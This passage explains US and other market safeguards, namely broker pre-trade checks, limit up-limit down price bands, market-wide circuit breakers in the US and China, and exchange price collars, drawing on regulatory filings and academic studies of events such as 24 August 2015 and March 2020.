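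Faster checks could also be worse. In Markets Media's *Why the SEC’s Market Access Rule is the Critical Test for Compliance* (2012), Theo Hildyard of Progress Software asked whether the controls could ever be truly effective if firms tended to make them as quick, "and therefore simple", as possible. His company sold software, which may have given him a reason to be sceptical of dedicated chips. A-Team Insight had already called the rule "pretty vague" and expected trouble once it became clear that some firms' checks were better than others. It suggested that differences in quality would partly explain why some checks were faster.

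Simplifying a broker's checks weakens some more than others. A chip can quickly compare an order's price with the market price, or add the order to a running total, without leaving anything out, because both are simple arithmetic. Checks that rely on a customer's history are harder. A fast trading program may have good reason to send many identical orders, so a simple cap on repeated orders has to be high to let them through, and a high cap will miss some real mistakes.

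Simplifying a check to make it faster can also make the limit stricter. Adding up a customer's orders across several exchanges takes time, because the totals have to travel between them. The SEC allows a broker to divide the limit instead, so that each exchange's check works without information from the others. For example, a broker can split a $1 million limit across five exchanges, with $200,000 on each. The broker can't raise the limit on one exchange to use credit left on another, so a customer that trades on only one exchange gets a fifth of its credit.

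Competition over speed seems to have left the requirement to check intact but put some pressure on the quality of the more complicated checks. Before the rule, a broker could attract fast customers by dropping its checks, but afterwards it had to do so through better engineering. The simple arithmetic that the fast chips could do would have been enough to stop Knight's router.

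## Limit up-limit down price bands

The market access rule required every broker to have limits but let each broker choose how tight to make them. After the Flash Crash, US regulators went further on share prices and applied the same limits to every venue. Under the limit up-limit down plan, computers calculate a price band for each stock throughout the trading day, and no venue may trade the stock outside its band. The bands replaced NYSE's slow mode and temporary circuit breakers that halted trading in a single stock after a sharp price move.

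### How the bands work

A stock's price bands are based on a reference price, the average price of its trades over the previous five minutes. Two central data processors, which already collect quotes and trades from all venues, calculate this average, add and subtract a fixed percentage to get an upper and a lower band, and broadcast both to the public. Under the plan's current text, in the SEC's *Notice of Filing of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026), the processors update the average continuously but move the bands only when it has changed by at least 1%. Each reference price stays in force for at least 30 seconds.

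The percentage depends on the type of stock and its closing price the day before:

| Previous closing price | Large companies and some funds | All other stocks |
|---|---|---|
| Above $3 | 5% | 10% |
| $0.75 to $3 | 20% | 20% |
| Below $0.75 | 15 cents or 75%, whichever is less | 15 cents or 75%, whichever is less |

The first column covers companies in the S&P 500 and Russell 1000 indexes, along with exchange-traded products (ETFs and similar securities) that trade more than $2 million a day. Leveraged funds, which aim to multiply an index's daily move, have bands that are wider in proportion to that multiple. In the last 25 minutes of the trading day, the percentages double for the first column and for other stocks at $3 or less.

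Suppose a large company's shares have traded at an average of $50 over the past five minutes, so the bands are $47.50 and $52.50. A big sell order then uses up every bid down to $47.50, and the next bid is $46. That bid can stay on display, but the processors mark it as non-executable and nobody may sell to it. If sellers now offer shares at $47.50, the lowest price allowed, the best offer equals the lower band and the stock enters a limit state. The bands then stop moving, and trading can continue within them.

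The limit state lasts at most 15 seconds. It ends sooner if buyers take all the shares offered at $47.50 or the sellers cancel their offers, and the processors then calculate new bands. With a new average of $49, the bands would be $46.55 and $51.45.

If some of the offers are still there after 15 seconds, the stock's main listing exchange declares a five-minute pause, and every venue stops trading the stock. Traders can still post bids and offers, so the pause gives buyers time to notice a low price and respond. The listing exchange then tries to reopen trading with an auction, which it may extend if it can't find a price. If the auction price is $46, that becomes the new reference price and the bands become $43.70 and $48.30. Other venues can't resume trading until they have the new bands.

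So the stock can still fall 8%, but the fall takes more than five minutes instead of a moment. In the Flash Crash, bids for Accenture went from about $30 to a penny in seven seconds. If its five-minute average price had been about $30, even the looser 10% band would have blocked every trade below $27.

A stock can also get stuck without entering a limit state. If the best bid is $46, below the lower band, and the best offer is $48, above it, nobody can sell at the bid, but the 15-second period doesn't start because the offer hasn't reached the band. This is called a straddle state. The listing exchange may then declare a pause if trading looks abnormal, and it writes its own policy for when to do so.

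### Why no venue gains by ignoring the bands

In 2010 a broker who found a stock in slow mode on NYSE could sell it on another exchange. A pause under the plan prevents this. Kelley Drye's *SEC Approves SRO Proposals to Address Extraordinary Volatility in Individual Stocks* (2012) explains that the duty to comply covers exchanges, automated trading venues and brokers that fill customers' orders in-house. Each exchange must also adopt a rule requiring its members to comply. FINRA has a similar rule for brokers, which it proposed making permanent in *Proposed Rule Change Relating to Rules Addressing the Regulation NMS Plan* (2019).

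A venue that ignored the bands would be easy to catch. The processors publish both trades and bands, so anyone can compare a trade's price with the band in force. In the earlier two-firm game, a fine slightly above 2 deters loosening if the regulator catches nearly every case, but the fine must be about 20 if it catches one in ten. A broker's credit threshold is much harder to check because it is inside the broker's own software.

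The venue's customers would not gain much either. Someone who bought shares at a bargain price outside the bands might not get to keep them, because exchanges can cancel trades at clearly wrong prices.

Venues need written procedures "reasonably designed" to prevent trades outside the bands, so a stray trade isn't automatically a violation. But the exchanges' 2015 assessment of the plan found that the bands had prevented such trades. The exchanges were assessing their own compliance, though outsiders could check this claim against public data.

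### Who writes the plan

The exchanges and FINRA wrote the plan together and filed it in April 2011 under Rule 608, an SEC rule that lets them propose joint rules for the whole market. The SEC approved it on 31 May 2012 as a one-year pilot. According to the SEC's *Order Approving the Seventh Amendment to the National Market System Plan*, the bands started on 8 April 2013, covered all stocks from that December, and first ran until the 4 p.m. close in February 2014. The SEC extended the pilot six times and made the plan permanent on 11 April 2019 with its *Order Approving the Eighteenth Amendment to the National Market System Plan*.

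Each member has one vote on the operating committee that runs the plan. A simple majority decides routine matters, but every member must sign an amendment and the SEC must approve it. If at least two-thirds of the members, but not all, support a change, the committee can only ask the SEC to make the change itself. A single exchange can therefore block the ordinary route to looser or tighter bands, whereas either firm in the two-firm game can loosen its limit alone.

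A member can leave only with the SEC's permission and 30 days' notice. When the SEC first published the plan, it asked whether the bands would still work if some exchanges left (SEC (2011)). The membership has since grown. The SEC's *Notice of Filing and Immediate Effectiveness of Amendment to the Plan* (2026) records that the Texas Stock Exchange joined in June 2026, which brought the total to 19. Five members have NYSE in their names, four have Cboe and three have Nasdaq, so three companies hold 12 votes, one short of two-thirds.

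Schelling warned that people who organise restraint among competitors may be serving themselves. The plan's main protection against this is the SEC, which publishes proposed amendments for comment and must find that they serve the public interest. Brokers, investors and off-exchange venues have seats on an advisory committee, which can comment before the members decide but cannot vote. When the SEC invited comments on making the plan permanent, one commenter urged it to put fund advisers and brokers on the operating committee. The plan's 2026 text still gives operating committee seats only to the exchanges and FINRA.

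### 24 August 2015

The bands were severely tested on Monday 24 August 2015, after prices had been falling around the world. Before the market opened, SPY, the large ETF that tracks the S&P 500, was already more than 5% below Friday's close, and E-mini futures had fallen to their own 5% limit, according to the SEC staff research note *Equity Market Volatility on August 24, 2015* (2015). Between 9:30 and 9:45, more than a fifth of S&P 500 companies and more than two-fifths of Nasdaq-100 companies hit lows at least 10% below their previous close. These figures come from the note's summary, reprinted in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*.

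InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* reported that SEC staff counted 1,278 trading pauses, 1,058 of them in 327 exchange-traded products and 220 in other stocks. The 327 products paused more than three times each on average, while 80% of exchange-traded products did not pause at all. Bats, an exchange operator, gave a higher total of 1,529 in Markets Media's *Exchanges Plan ‘Clearly Erroneous’ Revamp* (2016). The same article put the share in ETFs at about 83%, which matches the SEC staff's figures.

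ETFs were vulnerable because their prices depend on those of other securities. When a fund trades below the value of its holdings, market makers can buy the fund and sell the holdings, which pushes the two prices back together. To do this safely, they need to know what the holdings are worth. But nearly half of the securities held by ETFs did not start trading on NYSE at the open, because of safeguards against steep sell-offs. Some funds traded far below the value of their holdings. Missing prices can't be the whole explanation, because an ETF tracking the Nasdaq-100 was also extremely volatile even though all Nasdaq-listed stocks opened on time.

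The pauses seem to have caused further pauses. Eric Noll, chief executive of the broker Convergex, told an SEC committee that market makers often stayed out of the auctions that reopened trading, which perpetuated the cycle (SIFMA's *SEC Investor Advisory Committee meeting*). Suppose a fund with holdings worth $100 a share reopens at $80 because few buyers took part in the auction. With a 5% band it can then trade only between $76 and $84, so a rule meant to prevent trades at bad prices prevents trades near the fund's value. Buyers who would pay $95 push the price up to $84, no one wants to sell there, and after 15 seconds the fund pauses again.

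Market makers also worried that exchanges would cancel their trades. If a market maker buys the fund at $80 and sells the holdings at $95, and the exchange then cancels the purchase, the market maker has sold the holdings without owning the fund. Reggie Browne, who ran ETF trading at the broker Cantor Fitzgerald, said there had been disbelief about how exchanges would apply their cancellation rules in a market-wide event.

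Regulators had already tried to make cancellations predictable. After exchanges settled on a 60% threshold for cancelling Flash Crash trades, the SEC approved uniform cancellation rules in September 2010 for events affecting 20 or more securities, and gave FINRA less discretion to depart from them (National Law Review (2019)). The exchanges clarified their rules further after August 2015, and Browne said this let him trade in volatile markets without fearing that his trades would be cancelled.

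In 2016 Bats, Nasdaq and NYSE also planned to let every trade inside the bands stand, so that only trades outside them could be canceled. An SEC advisory group chaired by Noll had suggested this. When the SEC made the limit up-limit down plan permanent in 2019, some trades inside the wide bands then used at the open could still be canceled, and one commenter again asked for all trades inside the bands to stand.

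The main fix to reopenings came in November 2017. Until then, other venues could resume trading in a paused stock before the listing exchange had reopened it. Two amendments ended this, bringing buyers and sellers together in one auction. The listing exchanges also agreed on a common procedure for auctions that don't produce a price. They extend the auction in steps and widen the range of acceptable prices each time, so that more buyers have a chance to arrive. All venues used the same bands in 2015, but Katten's *Equity Market Volatility* lists the lack of a uniform approach among exchanges as one of the issues in the SEC staff's note.

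There were only 68 pauses on 24 June 2016, the day after Britain voted to leave the European Union, and Bats cited this as a sign of improvement. The new reopening rules can't have been the reason, because they took effect more than a year later. Prices also moved by different amounts and at different speeds on the two days, so comparing them shows little about the effect of the changes made in between.

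### What the studies found

When the SEC made the plan permanent, it relied on studies by its own economists and by the exchanges. These compared trading under the bands with trading under the temporary single-stock circuit breakers and with the time before either existed. The SEC's economists found less extraordinary transitory volatility, meaning sharp price moves that soon reverse, under the bands than under the circuit breakers, although the strength of the evidence depended on the method they used. The exchanges found fewer cancelled trades and fewer occasions when many trades were cancelled at once. Both found that over 90% of limit states ended in less than five seconds, well before a pause was due. The bands seem mostly to have held prices back only briefly, until traders resolved the limit state themselves.

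Another analysis, by contrast, found that stocks in the 10% group had more pauses and more cancelled trades under the bands than under the circuit breakers. The SEC replied that bad reference prices might explain this. When a stock opened without a trade, the processors at first used the midpoint between the best bid and offer, which could be far from a sensible price if few traders had posted quotes. A later amendment used the previous day's close instead, and pauses fell significantly. The drop supports the SEC's explanation but doesn't prove it, because the analysis covered only the period before the amendment.

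Before-and-after comparisons like these can't isolate the effect of the bands, because regulators also effectively banned stub quotes and introduced the market access rule after the Flash Crash, and some years are calmer than others. The exchanges submitted their assessment in May 2015, so it doesn't cover the turmoil of that August. The studies support the view that the bands reduced freak prices on ordinary days, but they are weaker evidence of how the bands work in a market-wide panic.

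The SEC also had to decide how wide to make the bands. Bands that are too wide let investors trade at absurd prices, while bands that are too narrow cause pauses that stop the market from finding the right price. Traders may also rush to trade as a price nears a limit, which is called the magnet effect. Until 2019 the bands were doubled from 9:30 to 9:45. Erroneous trades clustered in those fifteen minutes, and many pauses came right at 9:45, when the bands narrowed. The exchanges proposed ending the wider period, although they estimated from their own data that limit states and pauses at the open could quadruple for stocks and triple for exchange-traded products. They expected traders to adapt by quoting closer prices, and the SEC approved the change on condition that it be reviewed later. The LULD Plan's *LULD 2025 Annual Report* found no need to recalibrate the bands, though some securities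 still spent a significant part of the day in a straddle state.

### Where the bands do not reach

The bands cover stocks and exchange-traded products from 9:30 a.m. to 4 p.m. New York time. They don't cover options, futures, or rights and warrants, which let holders buy shares at a set price. Options and futures markets are still linked to the shares, and the SEC's economists commissioned an exploratory study of how the events of August 2015 and the bands affected them (SEC 2017).

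The largest gap in the bands' coverage has been at night. During the pandemic, brokers such as Robinhood and Interactive Brokers began letting customers trade around the clock on off-exchange venues like Blue Ocean. Exchanges then competed to follow. NYSE applied to the SEC for longer hours in October 2024, and Cboe and Nasdaq announced their own plans early in 2025, according to Doherty's *Nasdaq joins exchanges seeking to offer 24-hour equities trading*. Nasdaq's president said that far fewer orders were available overnight, which makes extreme prices more likely.

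The off-exchange venues had already set their own limits. Blue Ocean rejects orders more than 20% away from the last exchange price at 7:30 p.m., and other overnight venues generally use 20% too. They chose these limits without a common rule, and there is no sign that they are competing to loosen them. But a rival would gain almost nothing by dropping a limit this loose. Using Blue Ocean's data, the exchanges estimated that similar bands would affect about one security a night and less than 0.1% of trading volume. They approximated this by counting trades near the limit, because rejected orders never become trades.

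In July 2025 the exchange MEMX proposed extending the common bands to overnight trading, and 74% of the members it polled wanted them in all open hours (MEMX, *Evolving Investor Protections for 24 Hour Trading*, 2025). The plan's members proposed overnight bands in May 2026, and the SEC approved them on 5 August (SEC, *Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment*, 2026). The overnight bands will apply from 9 p.m. to 4 a.m., starting on 6 December 2026, when Nasdaq and NYSE Arca plan to open overnight.

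The night bands are simpler than the daytime ones and stay fixed until morning. They use two reference prices, the official close and the last sale at 7:45 p.m. The lower band is 20% below the lower price and the upper band is 20% above the higher one. If a stock closes at $50 and good news takes it to $55 by 7:45, it can trade overnight between $40 and $66. Each band must also be at least $3 from its reference price, or $1 for stocks that closed below $1.

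Orders outside the night bands fail but don't trigger an automatic pause, because the exchanges doubted that enough traders would be awake for a reopening auction. The listing exchange can halt a stock, but only for the rest of the night.

Breaches may also be harder to spot at night. FINRA adopted a limited, temporary exception in 2026 that lets firms report certain overnight trades after 8 a.m. (SEC's *Notice of Filing and Immediate Effectiveness of a Proposed Rule Change* (2026)). Outsiders may not be able to see a breach in those trades as it happens, even though the band is public.

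The exchanges plan to propose a second version in time for the last quarter of 2027, with bands that move with the price and perhaps narrower percentages. For now, trading from 4 a.m. to 9:30 a.m. and from 4 p.m. to 8 p.m. has no common bands. The exchanges set the night bands to end at 4 a.m. because companies often publish earnings before the market opens, and bands based on the previous day's prices would keep the stock's price from adjusting to the news.

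## Market-wide circuit breakers in the United States and China

Price bands apply to one stock at a time. US exchanges also have a market-wide circuit breaker, which halts trading in every stock on every venue once a share index drops by a set amount. China introduced a similar rule in January 2016 and suspended it after four trading days. Both rules applied to all venues at once, so no exchange could lose orders by being more cautious than its rivals, but the threshold was hard to choose.

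### From points to percentages

On 19 October 1987 the Dow fell 22.6%. A presidential task force led by Nicholas Brady blamed the crash partly on portfolio insurance, a strategy in which investors sell more index futures as share prices fall. According to the MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy's *Are Circuit Breakers Doing Their Job?*, the task force wanted the stock and futures markets to halt together, because sellers shut out of one would move to the other. Regulators therefore knew the weakness of halting only one market more than twenty years before NYSE's slow mode showed the same weakness in the Flash Crash.

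The SEC approved the first circuit breakers in 1988, and the exchanges have reset the thresholds three times since. This history comes from the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), which the exchanges and FINRA wrote with advisers from six financial firms.

| In force from | First halt | Second halt | Third halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 250 points (12%): 1 hour | 400 points (19%): 2 hours | None |
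| 1997 | 350 points (5.4%): 30 minutes | 550 points (8.5%): 1 hour | None |
| 1998 | 10%: up to 1 hour | 20%: up to 2 hours, or the rest of the day | 30%: rest of the day |
| 2013 | 7%: 15 minutes | 13%: 15 minutes | 20%: rest of the day |

The first three versions set their thresholds in Dow points, and the percentages in brackets are what those points were worth when the exchanges proposed or adopted them. A threshold in points gets tighter as the index rises. By late October 1997, the original 250 points would have been about 3% of the Dow, and even the new 350 points equaled 4.5%.

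On 27 October 1997 the Dow fell 350 points, and trading stopped for the first time under the rule, at 2:36 p.m. Trading resumed at 3:06, and the Dow lost another 200 points in 24 minutes. That reached the second threshold, which closed the market for the day because less than an hour of trading was left. SEC staff found that the Dow had fallen by 4.5% on 11 earlier days since 1945, and they saw little evidence that the market had been short of buyers. Many in the industry suspected that the two thresholds were too close together, and that traders had rushed to sell after the first halt because a second could shut them out until the next day.

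The exchanges responded in April 1998 by raising the thresholds sharply, so the rule did not halt trading in the Flash Crash. The Dow fell about 9%, but this was after 2:30 p.m., when the 10% halt no longer applied and closing the market required a 20% fall.

The current rule measures the fall in the S&P 500 from the previous day's close. A fall of 7% or 13% before 3:25 p.m. halts trading for 15 minutes, and each of these halts can happen only once a day. A fall of 20% at any time closes the market for the day. The S&P 500 covers more companies than the Dow, and because the E-mini and SPY track it, shares, futures and funds are easier to halt together.

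### How a halt can bring itself closer

Market-wide halts can also have a magnet effect, in which a rush to sell pulls the index towards the threshold. Subrahmanyam (1994) gave the standard argument in *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility*. Some traders, such as a fund that owes cash to departing investors, have to trade for reasons unrelated to the share price. They would normally spread their orders over the day, because a large order moves the price against them. A possible halt makes waiting risky, so they trade earlier than they would like and prices move more.

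Suppose the index is down 6%, trading halts when it is down 7%, and ten funds each have to sell $100 million of shares by the close. Every $250 million of sales pushes the index down by a quarter of a percentage point, and new buyers bring it back within an hour. If the funds spread their sales evenly over four hours, the index is never down more than 6.25%. If they all sell now because they fear a halt, their $1 billion of sales pushes the index down a full point and triggers one.

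This is a run, like a run on a bank. *Circuit breakers and market runs* (Bongaerts, De Luca and Van Achter, 2024) calls the circuit breaker the standard regulatory tool against runs in securities markets, but also "ill-understood and understudied".

*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and Wang, 2017; published with Hao Xing in the *Journal of Finance*, 2024) derives a magnet effect without assuming that anyone has to sell. Its model has two investors, one more optimistic than the other about what the stock will eventually pay. Without a circuit breaker, the price is an average of their valuations, weighted by their shares of total wealth. The optimist borrows money to hold extra stock, which is safe only while he can sell some if the price drops. Once the market closes he can't sell, and a further fall could leave him unable to repay. So by the time it closes, he has to sell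 all the stock he bought with borrowed money, and the price falls until the pessimist is willing to hold it, a level that depends only on the pessimist's valuation.

In a simplified example, the optimist values the stock at $100 and owns 90% of the wealth, while the pessimist values it at $90. The price is $99 without a halt and $90 at the halt. If each owned half the wealth, the price would fall only from $95 to $90. The halt therefore distorts the price more when the pessimist is poorer, which surprised the researchers.

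The optimist anticipates this, so he reduces his borrowing as the price nears the threshold. The price then falls further and becomes more volatile before any halt, and a halt becomes more likely. In the model, a tighter threshold makes a very large gap between the day's highest and lowest prices less likely, but it makes medium-sized gaps more common.

The model also implies that a regulator who relies on data from before the circuit breaker existed may set the threshold too tight. A 5% halt makes 5% falls more frequent, so the number of past 5% falls will be too low an estimate of how often the halt would be triggered.

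Halts can still leave investors better off overall. According to a later abstract of the paper, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Are "circuit breakers" overrated?* (2023), this depends on how much of the trading is irrational speculation and how much is risk sharing. A halt may do some good by stopping speculation, but it also keeps investors from sharing risk, which harms them.

The researchers tested the model on E-mini trades from 2013 to 2020, measuring at each moment how far the market was from the nearest threshold. Vereckey, in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, an article from MIT's business school, reports that volatility, trading volume and the likelihood of sharp falls all rose as the threshold got closer. These findings match the model. But a market close to the threshold has just fallen a long way, and big falls bring volatility with or without a circuit breaker,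 so it is hard to tell how much the threshold added to these effects.

### China's four trading days

The CSI 300, an index of 300 large companies listed in Shanghai and Shenzhen, lost 45% of its value between June and August 2015. The China Securities Regulatory Commission (CSRC) consulted the public on a circuit breaker that September, announced the rule on 4 December and brought it into force on 1 January 2016. If the CSI 300 rose or fell 5% from its previous close, trading in shares and index futures stopped for 15 minutes. A 7% move stopped trading for the day.

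On the first trading day, Monday 4 January, the index was down 5% at 1:12 p.m. After trading resumed, the loss reached 7% in less than seven minutes, and the market closed at 1:33. On Thursday the index was down 5% at 9:42 a.m., twelve minutes after the opening. Trading resumed at 9:57 and, according to the Hong Kong exchange's *Notification on Circuit Breaker Announcement* (HKEX, 2016), ended for the day at 9:58. Chinese investors had about 13 minutes of trading that day instead of the usual four hours. By then share prices had fallen 12% in Shanghai and 15% in Shenzhen since the end of December, according to the Bank of Finland's research institute (BOFIT, 2016). The CSRC suspended the rule that evening.

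Deng Ge, spokesman for the China Securities Regulatory Commission, said that the circuit breaker was not the main reason for the slump but that its "negative effect" had "outweighed its positive effect". Analysts and investors thought the two thresholds were too low and too close together, according to Fortune's *China Suspends Market Circuit Breaker After Stock Rout* (2016).

China set its two thresholds too close together, a mistake the United States had already made. The US thresholds were less than three percentage points apart in October 1997, and China's were two points apart. When Chinese trading resumed after a 5% fall, anyone still holding shares had to expect that one more small drop would lock them in until the next day. This risk was theoretical on Monday, but by Thursday investors had seen it happen, which may be why the market took only a minute to reach the second threshold.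 Two days are not much evidence, though, and worse news on Thursday could also have caused the faster fall.

The most detailed test comes from Jian, Zhu and colleagues, in *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers*. They searched minute-by-minute index futures data for jumps, which are price moves too abrupt to be ordinary volatility. In the ten trading days before the rule started, there were 13 jumps in 2,700 minutes of CSI 300 futures trading (0.48%). In the four days under the rule, there were 10 in 624 minutes (1.60%), and the average jump was more than twice as large.

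As the index approached the 5% threshold, jumps became more likely, but the chance of an ordinary price fall and the level of volatility stayed about the same. Traders became more eager to trade immediately, while the number of orders available to trade against changed little. In a comparison period without the rule, when the index also fell far enough that it would have triggered a halt, jumps were not significantly linked to the distance from where the threshold would have been.

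This supports a magnet effect, but the sample has only ten jumps. Jian and colleagues also left out everything after each 5% halt, because the halts would have biased the results. Their estimates therefore do not cover the minutes in which the market's loss grew from 5% to 7%, when a magnet effect should have been strongest.

Hui Chen, a co-author of *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, told Vereckey that China should have set its thresholds wider than America's because its share prices are normally more volatile. China's first threshold was instead two percentage points tighter.

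### The halts of March 2020

In 2016 a subcommittee of the SEC's advisory committee on market structure recommended moving the first US threshold from 7% back to 10%, citing evidence that Chinese selling had intensified as the market neared its limit. The exchanges kept 7%. The new thresholds went untested until the pandemic, which brought the first market-wide halt since 1997.

| Date in 2020 | Halt began | Lowest point of the day | Close |
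|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 a.m. | −8.0% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 a.m. | −9.6% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 a.m. | −12.2% | −12% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | −9.8% | −5.2% |

All four halts were at the 7% threshold, and the market never reached 13%. The Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Working Group concluded that the halts had calmed the market without causing harm. Quoted prices were unusually volatile on those days but settled soon after trading resumed. Every S&P 500 stock reopened within 15 minutes of the end of each halt. On most of the four days, more stocks hit their upper price band than their lower one after reopening, which means many prices were rebounding. But the exchanges were judging their own rule and could not observe what would have happened without it.

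Studies differ on how the halts affected trading. Li and Yao (2023), in *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?*, found that volatility and the gap between buying and selling prices increased immediately after trading resumed. But the halts also increased trading volume, especially purchases of the stocks that had fallen furthest, and Li and Yao concluded that the halts helped to stabilise the market after the initial disruption. A 2022 study by the World Federation of Exchanges, the exchanges' trade body, found that trading conditions generally improved after the halts, but that firms supplying buy and sell orders were more reluctant to do so after a market-wide halt than after a halt in a single stock.

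Chen saw no obvious signs that the market was malfunctioning as it neared the threshold, and he thought it would probably have been fine without the halts. But how well the market was working may be too narrow a test of whether the halts were useful. The MIT Golub Center points out that a pause also gives clearing houses, which guarantee futures trades, time to check their members' finances and collect payments from traders with losses.

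The working group also looked for a magnet effect. It argued that there was none at 7% because the index kept falling after each halt, so the market had been heading lower anyway. This argument is weak because a rush to sell could trigger a halt early even if the news would eventually have pushed the index below that level. The working group had better evidence from two days when the index neared a threshold without reaching it. On 11 March it fell 6.07%, short of the 7% threshold, and on 16 March it fell 12.18% and turned back before 13%. The World Federation of Exchanges study, *Circuit breakers and market quality*, also found that traders traded less aggressively just before the halts, which is the opposite of what the magnet effect predicts.

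That is hard to reconcile with the E-mini results, but the two studies differ in scope. The trade body studied shares around four halts, while Chen and colleagues studied futures over seven years, mostly on days without a halt. Three of the four halts came within six minutes of the opening, after bad news overnight, so there was very little trading in which to find a rush. Only the halt on 18 March followed a slide towards the threshold that lasted a couple of hours.

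The working group drew no conclusion about the 20% threshold because the market had never come close to it under the current rule. That threshold is the only one in the US that closes the market for the day, as China's 7% threshold did. Traders have much more to fear from losing the rest of the day than from losing 15 minutes of trading, so the March halts are weak evidence of how they would behave as the market approached 20%.

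### One threshold for every venue

In March 2020 sellers could not escape a halt by going to another exchange, as they had when NYSE slowed down in 2010. The data processors sent out the signal, and trading stopped in more than 9,000 stocks and funds and about 900,000 options contracts. Coordination was weakest with the futures market, because CME did not receive the processors' data. Its staff learned of each breach on a conference call and stopped trading by hand about a minute later. In those minutes traders exchanged about 4,400 futures and options contracts on CME.

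The futures market also had a different limit at night, when E-mini prices could fall no more than 5%. On three of the four mornings they had already hit that limit before the stock market opened, so traders could not tell from the futures price whether shares would open down 5% or 10%. CME raised its overnight limit to 7% in October 2020, at the request of an industry task force, to match the first threshold for shares. The trading firm Optiver, in *Market-wide circuit breakers*, still wants to extend the coordination between shares and futures to the hours before the market opens.

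When a whole market uses one threshold, a mistake in setting it affects everyone. When Knight Capital failed to connect its own limit, most of the loss fell on Knight. When China set its second threshold too close to its first, both of the country's stock exchanges closed twice in a week, and investors who had no part in the choice could not sell. No Chinese exchange had wider thresholds that week, so there was nothing to compare the rule with.

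Letting exchanges choose different thresholds would have brought back the problem of 2010, and the results would have been just as hard to interpret. A regulator can learn more from other countries, more than 30 of which had some form of trading halt or price limit by 2016, according to a guide cited by Chen and colleagues. The 2016 American subcommittee did use China's experience, but its conclusion that 7% was too tight did not hold up well in March 2020. China's thresholds differed from America's in level, spacing and the effect of reaching the second, and the market was different too, so it was difficult to tell which difference mattered.

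It is also hard to test a better design within one country, because a common rule can only be tested on the whole market. After the first early halt in March 2020, some members of the task force wondered whether the rule should start at 9:45 a.m. or have a higher threshold for the first 15 minutes. The task force rejected these ideas partly because they were untested. Other proposals are more ambitious. Chen thinks regulators should look for direct signs of disorderly trading instead of relying on price alone. Lera, Sornette and Ulmann (2019), in *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers*, found that in their model a halt that depends on volatility reduces the magnet effect. The task force valued the present rule for being simple and certain, and traders would find it harder to predict a halt that depended on volatility or on somebody's judgement.

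The US halt is triggered so rarely that a wrong threshold can survive for a long time. The 10% threshold was in place from 1998 until the Flash Crash showed it was wrong, and replacing it took almost three more years. China's regulator corrected its mistake in four trading days, by removing the halt rather than choosing better thresholds. It could act quickly because the market had made the mistake obvious and one body could change the rule for everyone. In July 2021 NYSE asked the SEC to make the American thresholds permanent, and the SEC's *Notice of Filing of Proposed Rule Change* (2021) records that NYSE expected every other stock exchange to submit substantively identical rules.

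## Price collars and halts that each exchange sets for itself

US exchanges share common price bands and market-wide halts, but each can add stricter limits of its own. The usual one is a price collar, which stops an order from trading too far from the current market price. In Europe, each venue also sets its own halts. If competition weakens limits that exchanges choose for themselves, the effect should be visible here, because rivals trade the same shares and an exchange can propose new settings at any time. There is little sign of this among stock exchanges. The best-documented failure of this period, at the bank Citigroup in 2022, had causes other than competition.

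### How a collar works

A large market order can use up the sensible bids and carry on into absurd ones. A collar sets the worst price the order can reach. NYSE's *Trading Collar Customer Notice* (2015) gives the percentages that the exchange used that year:

| Best bid or offer | Collar |
|---|---|
| Up to $25 | 10% |
| Above $25, up to $50 | 5% |
| Above $50 | 3% |

NYSE measured the lower collar from the best bid on any exchange and the upper collar from the best offer. Suppose the best bid for a large company's shares is $100, so the lower collar is $97. A broker sends NYSE a market order to sell 5,000 shares, and the bids there are $100 for 2,000 shares, $98 for 1,500 and $96 for another 1,500. The first 3,500 shares sell for $347,000, but the collar prevents the rest from selling at $96. The common price bands would have allowed that last sale, because the lower band is $95 when the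 five-minute average is $100.

The collar adds less for cheaper shares. For a $24 share, it would block sales below $21.60, but a large company's band would already block sales below $22.80. The collars also did not apply to the opening and closing auctions or to manual trades.

A collar is much milder than NYSE's old slow mode, because it stops one order at one price and lets the next order trade. The broker in the example can send the remaining 1,500 shares to another exchange, but NYSE keeps the trades it has already completed. According to the SEC, when NYSE proposed the collar in a 2015 filing, it also asked to drop a volatility mechanism that no other exchange used.

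Nasdaq followed with a check called limit order protection, which it proposed in July 2016 (SEC (2016)). A limit order names the worst price the customer will accept, and someone who mistypes that price can trade at it. That November, Nasdaq proposed to amend the check and add a collar for pegged orders, whose prices move with the market's quotes (SEC (2016)). It has since included the protection in its plans for overnight trading, according to a 2026 SEC notice.

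### Limits that members can adjust

A collar that applies to every order on an exchange works as a common limit for the brokers who trade there, because none of them can switch it off, but it is a firm-chosen limit for the exchange. An American exchange that wants to change its collar must file the proposal with the SEC, which publishes it for comment, so rivals and customers can see when an exchange loosens its collar. By contrast, nobody outside Knight Capital could have seen that the firm's $2 million limit was not connected to anything.

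Other exchange checks let the member choose the limit. MIAX Pearl Equities, a smaller US stock exchange, rejects any order above a maximum size. Its risk guide (MIAX, 2023) describes this protection as mandatory, with a default maximum of 25,000 shares that the member can change to anything from one share to one million. For a $100 stock, the default allows an order worth $2.5 million and the highest setting allows one worth $100 million. Members must therefore have a limit, but it can be as high as 40 times the default.

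Exchanges also offer optional risk tools, which brokers may use to carry out the checks that US law requires of them. An exchange risks no business by offering such a tool, because members that don't want it can leave it off. This also means that the tool doesn't limit those members.

### Halts in Europe

European Union law requires every trading venue to be able to halt or restrict trading when a price moves sharply in a short time, but lets each venue choose the thresholds. These must suit how heavily people trade the security, how the market works and who uses it. The *Final Report On Systematic Internaliser notification* (2025) from the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates the national regulators, describes how this works and what ESMA wanted to change.

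In Europe, an exchange that handles much of the trading in a security must notify its national regulator when it halts that trading. National regulators then decide together whether other venues should halt as well. In the United States, a pause in one stock applies to every venue automatically. The European procedure could be useful in a crisis that lasts for hours, but officials are unlikely to reach a decision during a crash that lasts five minutes.

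After the energy crisis of 2022, EU legislators tightened the law in March 2024. Venues must also be able to halt trading in emergencies and must publish the principles behind their settings. If a venue fails to halt a disorderly market, the national regulator can step in.

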